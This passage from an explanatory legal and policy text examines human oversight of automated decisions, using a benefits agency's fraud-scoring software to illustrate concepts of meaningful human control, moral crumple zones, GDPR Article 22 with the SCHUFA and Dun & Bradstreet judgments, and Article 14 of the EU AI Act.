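These arrangements differ in mathematical power. A computer that can ask questions repeatedly can work out everything it could by asking one question at the end, and some things it couldn't. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that the arrangements with the most human input have the greatest potential for safety and transparency. That potential may not be realised in practice, because the mathematics treats the human as an oracle that never gets tired. A caseworker who had to answer twenty questions about each of forty files might answer worse than if she had to answer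 one question per file.

Chiodo and colleagues recognise that people are not oracles. In theory, a planner that asks a driver twenty yes-or-no questions could instead ask for a single choice at the end from a list of every possible combination of answers. But the list would have more than a million entries, too many for anyone to use. Two arrangements can therefore be mathematically equivalent while only one of them gives a person any control.

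The two schemes treat approval differently. Baum and Laux classify a person as in the loop if her approval is necessary. Chiodo and colleagues classify her as a trivial monitor if she can only accept or block what the software proposes, because she cannot change it. The table applies both schemes to the caseworker.

| Arrangement | Her position | Her contribution |
|---|---|---|
| She sees a score and decides the claim herself | In the loop | Endpoint action |
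| The software drafts a decision, which takes effect only if she approves it | In the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| The software drafts a decision, which takes effect unless she blocks it within an hour | On the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| She and the software exchange questions and corrections until she decides | In the loop | Involved interaction |

A claimant probably learns more from knowing what a human can contribute to a decision than from knowing the human's position in the process. A caseworker who can only block a refusal cannot replace it with a payment, and the claimant gets no money while the claim remains undecided. The power to stop a machine is most useful where stopping is safe, as it is for many factory robots, and much less useful where people depend on getting a decision.

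It can be hard to tell which arrangement an agency has. Software could ask the caseworker a series of questions and then ignore her answers, and the screen would look the same. An inspector would have to examine the program, and even then it is difficult to prove that the caseworker's answers make a difference. Chiodo and colleagues also find a drawback to closer involvement. Repeated exchanges make it harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake, though they make the result easier to explain, because they break one long opaque calculation into shorter ones separated by questions that people can understand.

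Neither scheme describes the quality of the caseworker's judgement. Baum and Laux address part of this with a separate distinction between a person who forms her view independently of the system and one who forms it through the system. Their example of the latter is an intensive care doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that she has learned to see risk as it does. She can still overrule the system, but she is a poor check on mistakes she now shares. The same could happen to a caseworker who has seen so many thousands of high scores for people who miss appointments that she has come to find missed appointments suspicious herself.

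### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments agreed that people should keep control over the use of force, but there was no detailed account of what that required. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has very little control, even though he is in the loop.

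In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical work on when a person controls her actions in the way that moral responsibility requires. For example, a man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to go outside and help a stranger, and still be unable to do it. His mind causes what he does, but his behaviour does not respond to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people and machines acting together can fail in the same way. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, called tracking and tracing.

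Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. A system can have a good record without meeting this requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an algorithm that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed to make no mistakes. It was actually detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

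Fraud-scoring software could fail in the same way. Suppose it has learned from old cases that people who miss appointments often commit fraud, and its scores have been fairly accurate for years. An honest claimant then misses three appointments because she is ill. If the software scores her as high as a fraudster, it is tracking missed appointments instead of fraud. Having a caseworker in the loop does not fix this if the caseworker goes along with the score.

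The reasons that the system tracks can belong to designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the caseworker, so a system that decides claims without any caseworker could in principle satisfy the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, so tracking does not guarantee good results.

A harder problem is deciding whose reasons should count. Parliament may want every eligible person to receive the benefit, the finance ministry may want to spend less, and the caseworker may want time to hear people's explanations. No software setting can satisfy all three. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who disagree about the right norms will also disagree about whether a system meets the condition. This makes the condition less useful in the disputes where an agency would want guidance.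 The concept remains relatively vague and contested in law, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a philosophical paper on the framework.

Tracing links a system's actions to a person who is responsible for them. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling his car at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would drive. With complex technology, the responsible person may be someone other than the operator. A pilot ought to check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let him do his job, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that. If one of them failed to do their part, that person may be responsible for an accident.

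Meaningful human control requires more than being able to trace a decision to a named person. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes the condition in full, which is that the system's actions must be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" in at least one person who designs or interacts with it. Suppose a caseworker has two minutes for each file and wrongly refuses a claim because she never reached the doctor's letter. The refusal can be traced to the manager who set the limit. If he knew how the limit would affect people with complicated claims, the condition may be met, and he bears considerable blame. If he copied the figure from another office and nobody else understood the consequences, nobody had meaningful control over those refusals.

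### What an effective overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system and everyone around it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the individual overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that a person can do this reliably only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They also use these four conditions to assess Article 14 of the AI Act.

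Causal power means that she can change the system or its effects. She can still disagree with a score despite the time limit, but that right may not give her causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only appear to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. Her right to disagree is a pseudo-option if a fraud team automatically reverses her decision whenever she clears a high-scoring claim. It is not much better if clearing such a claim requires a written justification that takes ten minutes, because she could then do it only a few times a day.

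Epistemic access is the condition that the two-minute limit damages most. She must know enough to recognise the risk and see what would reduce it, though she does not need perfect knowledge. In two minutes she can read the score and perhaps the first page of the file, but she will not find a letter on page thirty. The agency could ask the provider for software that explains its scores. Sterz and colleagues consider this a possible way to improve access, but an explanation helps only if she has time to compare it with the file.

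The definition of self-control covers more than character. The person must be able to choose any of the courses open to her and then follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The caseworker's job is hurried rather than dull, but thirty files an hour would also wear down most people's attention. She may decide that a claim deserves twenty minutes and find that she cannot spare them. It is debatable whether she then lacks self-control or causal power, because the boundary between the two conditions is not very clear.

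A caseworker has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks she is there to reduce. Most caseworkers probably do, although the agency could undermine this by rewarding them for the number of files they close. The agency also has to tell them which risks matter. Refusing an honest claimant and paying a dishonest one are both mistakes, and a diligent caseworker who cares only about preventing fraud may do nothing to protect people's rights.

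The caseworker therefore lacks adequate access to the facts, and possibly self-control as well. Because all four conditions are necessary, the agency cannot make up for this by giving her more authority or choosing more conscientious staff. It would have to give her more time or fewer files. These conclusions come from an argument about what reducing a risk requires, and experiments would be needed to show how much time is enough. Sterz and colleagues present their account as one of several possible. It is less useful to someone who thinks a claimant is owed a human answer whether or not this reduces any risk.

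The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, draws on their work to define human oversight. Its definition requires the "active involvement" of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight always means a position on the loop. In their view, a person who merely supplies a necessary step is part of the process and does not oversee it, although the same person can hold both roles. The caseworker would then have to decide claims with the help of the scores and also judge whether the scores were any good, so she would partly be reviewing her own work. Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent look for patterns across cases, which the supervisor could do. They also suggest designing the software to flag cases where the person's judgement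 differs from an independent benchmark.

### The moral crumple zone

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. A caseworker who had no real chance to see a mistake is therefore hard to blame for it. In practice, people may blame her anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

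One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the aircraft returned control to the pilots and switched to a mode in which the computer no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Another tried to take over, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

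The angle eventually became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators found a combination of causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors on this model and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where they monitored more than they flew. Elish also notes that under US certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot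 a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

The metaphor simplifies the case. The pilots made a basic error, and for more than a minute they had enough height to recover from it. Elish does not claim that they were blameless, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. She objects that public blame stopped with them, when designers, managers and regulators had shaped what they could do. Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and how the American press covered them, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

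Operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians' only sign that something was wrong was that patients complained of pain. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries had placed the fault with the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form more easily when an accident is sudden and public, and when an operator was visibly in a position to act.

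The caseworker is in this position every day. If a newspaper discovered that the agency had wrongly refused hundreds of sick claimants, the minister could truthfully reply that a human had decided every case. The caseworkers would then take the blame for scores they could not check and a time limit they did not set. The agency would find it harder to shift the blame this way if it published the time limit, the number of files per caseworker and the name of the manager who approved both.

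## Decisions based solely on automated processing under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made about people without real human involvement. This gives a benefits agency that uses fraud scores a legal reason to require that a caseworker decide every claim, since the caseworker's involvement may take the agency's decisions outside the rule. Whether it does depends on how much the caseworker contributes and, since a 2023 court judgment, on how much the fraud score influences the outcome.

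### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The rule began with Article 2 of the French data protection law of January 1978, which covered decisions that involved assessing somebody's behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision even partly on an automated profile of the person. Public authorities and companies could use a profile, as long as it was not their only basis. The law also let people find out and challenge the reasoning behind automated results that others used against them.

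The EU adopted the weaker of the two French rules in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Member states had to give everyone a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing that evaluated them, for example on their performance at work or creditworthiness. During negotiations in 1990, the European Commission justified this right by arguing that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and lose this influence when an institution judges them only by their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

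The second reason applies to more cases than the rule covers. An official who defers to a computer still makes the decision, so on a literal reading of "solely", Article 15 does not apply. The word has long worried lawyers, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from a London barristers' chambers, but the GDPR kept it. Article 22 differs from Article 15 mainly in that it applies directly in every member state, allows automated decisions with the person's explicit consent, and requires stronger safeguards.

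### What Article 22 restricts and allows

Article 22(1) applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The data protection authorities explained these conditions in joint guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Their examples of a legal effect include the refusal of child benefit or housing benefit. A refused loan or job application would usually count as similarly significant.

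An organisation may still make such decisions under one of three exceptions:

| Exception | What it requires | Could the benefits agency use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The decision is necessary for making or performing a contract with the person | No, because a claimant has no contract with the agency |
| Law | EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards | Yes, if parliament has passed such a law |
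| Consent | The person explicitly agrees | Very doubtful, because someone who needs the money can hardly refuse |

The agency would therefore need a statute. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something national law may authorise, but does not itself authorise anything.

When an organisation bases a solely automated decision on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article requires only "suitable measures". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that these measures must include the same three rights, as well as appropriate statistical methods and precautions against errors and discrimination.

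Human intervention in this sense comes after the decision, when the person affected asks for it. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the power to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies. If software rejected a claim because the claimant had missed three appointments, she could send a letter from her doctor, and the reviewer would have to consider it.

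Article 22(4) also prohibits automated decisions based on health data or other specially protected information unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. An agency that wanted its software to read doctors' letters would need a law that met this stricter test.

Article 22(1) describes a "right", which led to a long dispute about whether people had to invoke it. If they did, a company could automate decisions until somebody objected, and people who did not know about the software would have no protection. The guidelines treated the article as a general prohibition. The CJEU agreed in SCHUFA, calling the provision "a prohibition in principle" that nobody needs to invoke individually. An organisation must therefore establish that an exception applies before it starts automating decisions, and a data protection authority can act without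 waiting for a complaint.

### How much human involvement is enough

Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. If an employee routinely applies automated profiles without any influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much people contribute and at what stage.

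A caseworker who has two minutes for each file probably fails this test, however much authority and competence she has, because she cannot consider all the relevant data in that time. The agency could therefore change its legal position by giving her more time.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar question in April 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not satisfied that the staff had played much more than a symbolic part, and it treated the decisions as automated. The result is encouraging for people who suspect that nobody really looked at their case, because they can rarely prove it themselves.

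A reviewer who has enough time and nearly always agrees with the software is harder to judge, since careful checking and inattention can leave the same records. Under the guidelines, the test is whether she actually influences the result, but they don't specify how an authority should measure this. Research on how often people approve automated results as a matter of routine is relevant, but an average from an experiment cannot show what happened in a particular office.

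### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method in general terms, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

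The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated score. The requirement of automated processing was also met, because SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling. On whether the score significantly affected the person, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" where the score was too low. A score with that much influence has a significant effect even if someone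 else signs the refusal.

The important step was treating the score itself as the decision, rather than asking whether an employee at the bank had considered the loan application. Nobody at SCHUFA had considered the score, so the bank employee's involvement became much less relevant.

The Court's main practical argument was that a narrower reading would leave people without protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. After the judgment, both the credit agency and the lender must comply with Article 22, as the data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

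SCHUFA could continue to calculate scores if one of the exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German law on scoring, which regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The CJEU left it to that court to determine whether the law met the GDPR's requirements.

The weakest part of the judgment is its reliance on one account of how banks behave. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, it is not obvious that a score is a decision, and the CJEU settled the matter by relying on the Wiesbaden court's account. If another court heard evidence that lenders approve a third of applicants with low scores, the answer would be uncertain, because the CJEU did not specify how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it.

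Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a public agency two weeks later. The Austrian employment service had planned to use software that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, while its counsellors would make the final decision. A lower court had found that the counsellors' role was enough to keep the system outside Article 22. The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed and sent the case back, requiring the lower court to examine how far the calculated result determined what the counsellors did.

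### What the organisation must explain

The CJEU's next major judgment on automated decisions was *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not be relied on to pay. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

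An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then accepted the company's claim that it had already complied. CK went back to court, where an expert recommended disclosing the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also recommended disclosing a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company had applied its formula consistently.

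The CJEU based its answer on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It held that this gives them a genuine right to an explanation, because they cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person see which of her data it used and how.

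Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. CK might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for longer. An organisation cannot use a system's complexity as a reason for refusing to explain it.

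Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company that claims trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

This approach is probably more useful to most people than the formula would be, but a simple explanation is difficult to verify. CK had good reason to distrust what the company told her, and a statement about how her result would have changed is only as reliable as the company that makes it. She can check whether her own data are correct, but she will usually need an authority or a court to check the rest.

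### The fraud score under both judgments

Unlike SCHUFA, the benefits agency both runs the software and decides the claims, so the argument about a gap between two companies is weaker. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many organisations are involved. Hamburg's data protection commissioner also saw wider consequences. On the day of the judgment, he compared AI systems that prepare decisions with credit agencies, according to *Hamburg*, DataGuidance's summary of his opinion.

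The main question is how strongly caseworkers rely on the score. If they refuse 950 of every 1,000 claims with a high score, the agency looks much like the banks in SCHUFA. The agency might reply that the software is accurate and that its caseworkers would have refused the same claims without the scores. It could test this by giving them a sample of high-scoring files with the scores hidden. If they still refused about 95%, the agency would have a good argument that they decide for themselves. If they refused 40%, the score would be responsible for more than half of the refusals, and it would be hard to deny that the agency draws strongly on it.

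Some agencies use a score only to select claims for investigation. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies to that selection depends on what the investigation involves. A phone call to confirm an address probably does not affect a claimant significantly. If the agency stops her payments for three months while it investigates, the effect is serious even if an investigator eventually clears her. In that case, selecting her for investigation could be the decision based solely on automated processing.

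If the score counts as a decision, the agency needs a law that authorises it and contains the safeguards that the CJEU requires. A general power to prevent fraud might not be enough. The claimant could also ask for the kind of explanation that CK won. The agency might have to tell her that three missed appointments raised her score and that only one would have left her below the threshold. She would then know which fact to dispute and why the doctor's letter matters. Before buying the software, the agency should make sure that the provider will supply this information, since the agency cannot explain a score that it does not understand.

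### Whether a nominal reviewer avoids the rule

The main objection to Article 22 is that an organisation can avoid it by adding a person who has no effect on the decision. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue more broadly that EU technology law repeatedly inserts people into automated processes without establishing what they contribute, and that these people can easily become rubber stamps. They also doubt the value of human intervention after an automated decision, because it is unclear whether it corrects anything or is largely symbolic.

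Adding a person to the decision could leave the claimant worse off. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) examines several legal responses to automation, including Europe's, and concludes that simply inserting or removing a human often harms the value that lawmakers wanted to protect. This could happen under Article 22. A claimant refused by software alone has a right to human intervention and to an explanation of the automated decision. If a caseworker spends ten seconds approving the refusal and a court accepts that as human involvement, the claimant may lose those rights and gain almost nothing in return. She could still use the ordinary appeal procedure, but she might not know that software had influenced the result.

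The SCHUFA judgment resolves much of this objection. An organisation that follows a score almost automatically can no longer rely on having a person at the end of the process, because the score may already be the decision. The judgment is also easier for an authority to apply than the guidelines, because the authority can start with figures on how often decisions follow the score. The guidelines require it to find out whether the reviewer was competent and what she considered, which is difficult months later.

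The tests in the guidelines and in SCHUFA can give different results. A caseworker with an hour for each file and full authority to disagree would satisfy the guidelines, but if she still followed the score in 95% of cases, the agency might fail under SCHUFA. The CJEU has not explained whether careful agreement counts as drawing strongly on a score. The better view is that it should not, provided the organisation can show that the person would have noticed a mistake. Otherwise, human review would carry no legal weight where the software was accurate enough that the reviewer usually agreed with it.

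A claimant also lacks evidence, because she sees her own refusal but not the figures for the whole office. The protection therefore depends heavily on authorities that are willing to investigate. An organisation that gives a score moderate weight can also remain outside Article 22, even if the score is wrong and makes the difference between approval and refusal. Other laws cover some of these cases. Article 14 of the AI Act will require human oversight of the fraud score whether or not a caseworker makes the final decision, and the Platform Work Directive protects platform workers from systems that only support decisions.

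### The proposed reform

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the pending Digital Omnibus. The article currently begins with a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new text would instead state that an organisation may make significant decisions solely by automated means only under one of the three existing exceptions. It would also change the contract exception so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

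EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from the present prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, expects it to make automated decisions easier. Their objection to the new opening is only partly convincing, because an automated decision outside the three exceptions would still be illegal. The change might matter in borderline cases, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and may read a list of permitted cases more broadly.

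The change to the contract exception is more important. A customer can now argue that an automated credit check was unnecessary because an employee could have assessed her application. That argument would fail under the proposal. Businesses would gain legal certainty, and many customers would lose their best argument for having a person decide first, though they could still ask for human intervention afterwards. The change would not help the benefits agency, which has no contract with claimants.

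The member states may not support the rewrite. The Council, which represents their governments, began work in February 2026 on a first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. But an early draft is weak evidence of what the governments will defend in negotiations, and they did not settle their position until October, when the Council announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, after which the two institutions will negotiate with the Commission. The original Article 22 therefore remains in force in December 2026.

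## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Article 26 requires the benefits agency, as deployer, to assign this oversight to suitable people. A careful caseworker may be enough to keep the agency outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but she cannot make its software comply with Article 14, because compliance depends on how the provider designed it. For the fraud score, Articles 14 and 26 start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest.

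### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* web page gives the current wording. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them "effectively" during use. Even thorough testing before sale does not replace this oversight. Software that showed a supervisor only one claim's score at a time would probably also fail the requirement, because the supervisor could not see a pattern across thousands of claims.

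Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. An example of such misuse is a busy office treating a high score as proof of fraud when the provider meant it only as a reason to look at the file. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot sell badly trained software and rely on the supervisor to catch its mistakes. The paragraph does not give claimants a right to have a human decide their case regardless of the system's error rate.

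Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that are proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the software where technically feasible, identify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software might give no score when half of a claim's records are missing, or the provider's instructions might call for a second caseworker at the agency to re-examine one refusal in twenty. The provider has to identify both kinds of measure before the software goes on sale, so much of the agency's oversight will follow the provider's plan.

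Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. In the benefits agency, the supervisor is the obvious person to assign.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What the supervisor would need |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | To know that the developers had few claims from self-employed people to train it on, and to see weekly figures that would reveal a sudden rise in high scores in one district |
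| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Information on how easily people come to accept scores, and figures on how quickly caseworkers refuse high-scoring claims |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | To know exactly what a score of 80 means |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | To be able to suspend scoring after a flood, correct a claimant's score, and undo its effects |
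| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop control, and a way for caseworkers to continue paying claims without scores |

Ability (c) is harder to exercise than it looks, because a score of 80 could mean either an 80% chance of fraud or that the claim looks more suspicious than 80% of the others. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 claims are fraudulent. Even if the software ranked all 200 in the top fifth, only 10% of those 2,000 claims would be fraudulent. A supervisor who mistook the ranking for a probability would overestimate the risk about eightfold.

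Claimants may get no money while the agency's system is stopped under ability (e). In its guide to Article 14, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, recommends that deployers be able to deactivate a system immediately and also have a continuity plan for the work that depends on it (AESIA, 2025). Reversing an output under (d) also has limits. The agency can pay arrears to someone it wrongly refused, but it cannot give her back a flat she lost in the meantime.

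The five abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and only for people "to whom human oversight is assigned". If the agency assigns oversight to the supervisor alone, then read literally, (b) does not require the provider to make the caseworkers aware of automation bias, although they are the ones who see a score before every decision. This would be strange, because (b) specifically mentions systems that give people recommendations for their decisions. The agency can avoid this by assigning some of the oversight to the caseworkers.

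Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires a human in the loop. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has confirmed the match may just agree.

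The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but it applies only where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. The exception could remove the check where people need it most, because police and border authorities are among the most likely users of this technology and a mistaken match can lead to an arrest.

### What the deployer has to do

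Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from the German engineering association VDE, lists the deployer's other main duties: to follow the provider's instructions, carry out the oversight measures, make sure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

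The duty to suspend is important because Article 14 gives the supervisor the ability to stop the system but does not require him to use it. Under Article 26, the agency must stop using the software if, for example, he finds that it scores sick people as fraudsters. A supervisor who has to wait for a monthly board meeting before switching it off arguably lacks the necessary authority.

"Support" presumably includes time and staff, though the Act gives no figures. If the provider's instructions require a second review of 5% of refusals and the agency has only enough staff to review 1%, it cannot comply just by training them. It must find more staff or process fewer claims with the software. The caseworkers' two-minute limit raises the same problem if they share in the oversight.

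### How Article 14 differs from Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions in which no person really took part, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to correct the system.

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Significant decisions about a person, based solely on automated processing | High-risk AI systems, even if they only assist |
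| Main duty falls on | The organisation that makes the decision, or calculates a score that largely determines it | The provider, with further duties for the deployer under Article 26 |
| Decisions without a human | Illegal unless an exception applies | Possible, if people can oversee the system |

If parliament authorised the agency to let software decide simple claims alone, with the safeguards the CJEU requires, Article 22 would permit this and Article 14 would not forbid it. The supervisor would still have to be able to monitor, override and stop the software. If caseworkers instead spent an hour on every file and often disagreed with the score, but nobody could get a wrong score corrected or turn the scoring off, the agency would have a good case under Article 22, but the provider would probably be in breach of Article 14.

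In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, are more doubtful in light of the SCHUFA judgment. They point out that the CJEU considered the whole process of granting a loan, while the Act covers what the provider and the deployer each do. Even if an agency's caseworkers are well trained, know about automation bias and have full authority to disagree with a score, the score might still determine nearly every outcome.

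This seems right, so the agency needs different evidence for each law. For Article 22 of the GDPR, it needs figures on how often decisions follow the score. For Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider needs to show what overseers can see and change. The GDPR also covers simpler software than the Act does. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring system probably does not meet the Act's definition of AI.

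### What "effective" oversight means

The Act does not define effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for it, but no court has to adopt them. Paragraph 2 gives some guidance, since oversight that does nothing to reduce risk can hardly be effective. However, it does not specify how much oversight must reduce risk. If the software flags 100 honest claimants a month and the agency's staff correct 60 of these errors, the oversight has done some good, but 40 people still lose their benefits.

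Measuring effectiveness also requires agreement about which outputs are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss software that selects job applicants for interview. The provider's own fairness test requires the selection rate for a minority group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The software picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the test, though selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

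The employer's overseer might reasonably conclude that nothing unfair happened, or she might find discrimination in a case that passes the provider's test. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that she is not bound by that test and must consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics and more on context. To assess whether she is a good overseer, an inspector would first have to decide whether she was right about the applicants.

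### Why the Act requires only awareness of automation bias

The Act's wording on automation bias is weak. Article 14(4)(b) only requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it, whereas VDE's summary lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things human oversight must ensure. A caseworker who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong score because she has thirty more files to get through.

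Laux and Ruschemeier found little explanation in the legislative history for Article 14's reference to automation bias, which was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. An opinion of the European Parliament cited experiments and called for safe design and training to overcome the bias, but the final recitals do not include this explanation. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names no other, even though people can also make the opposite mistake and distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are.

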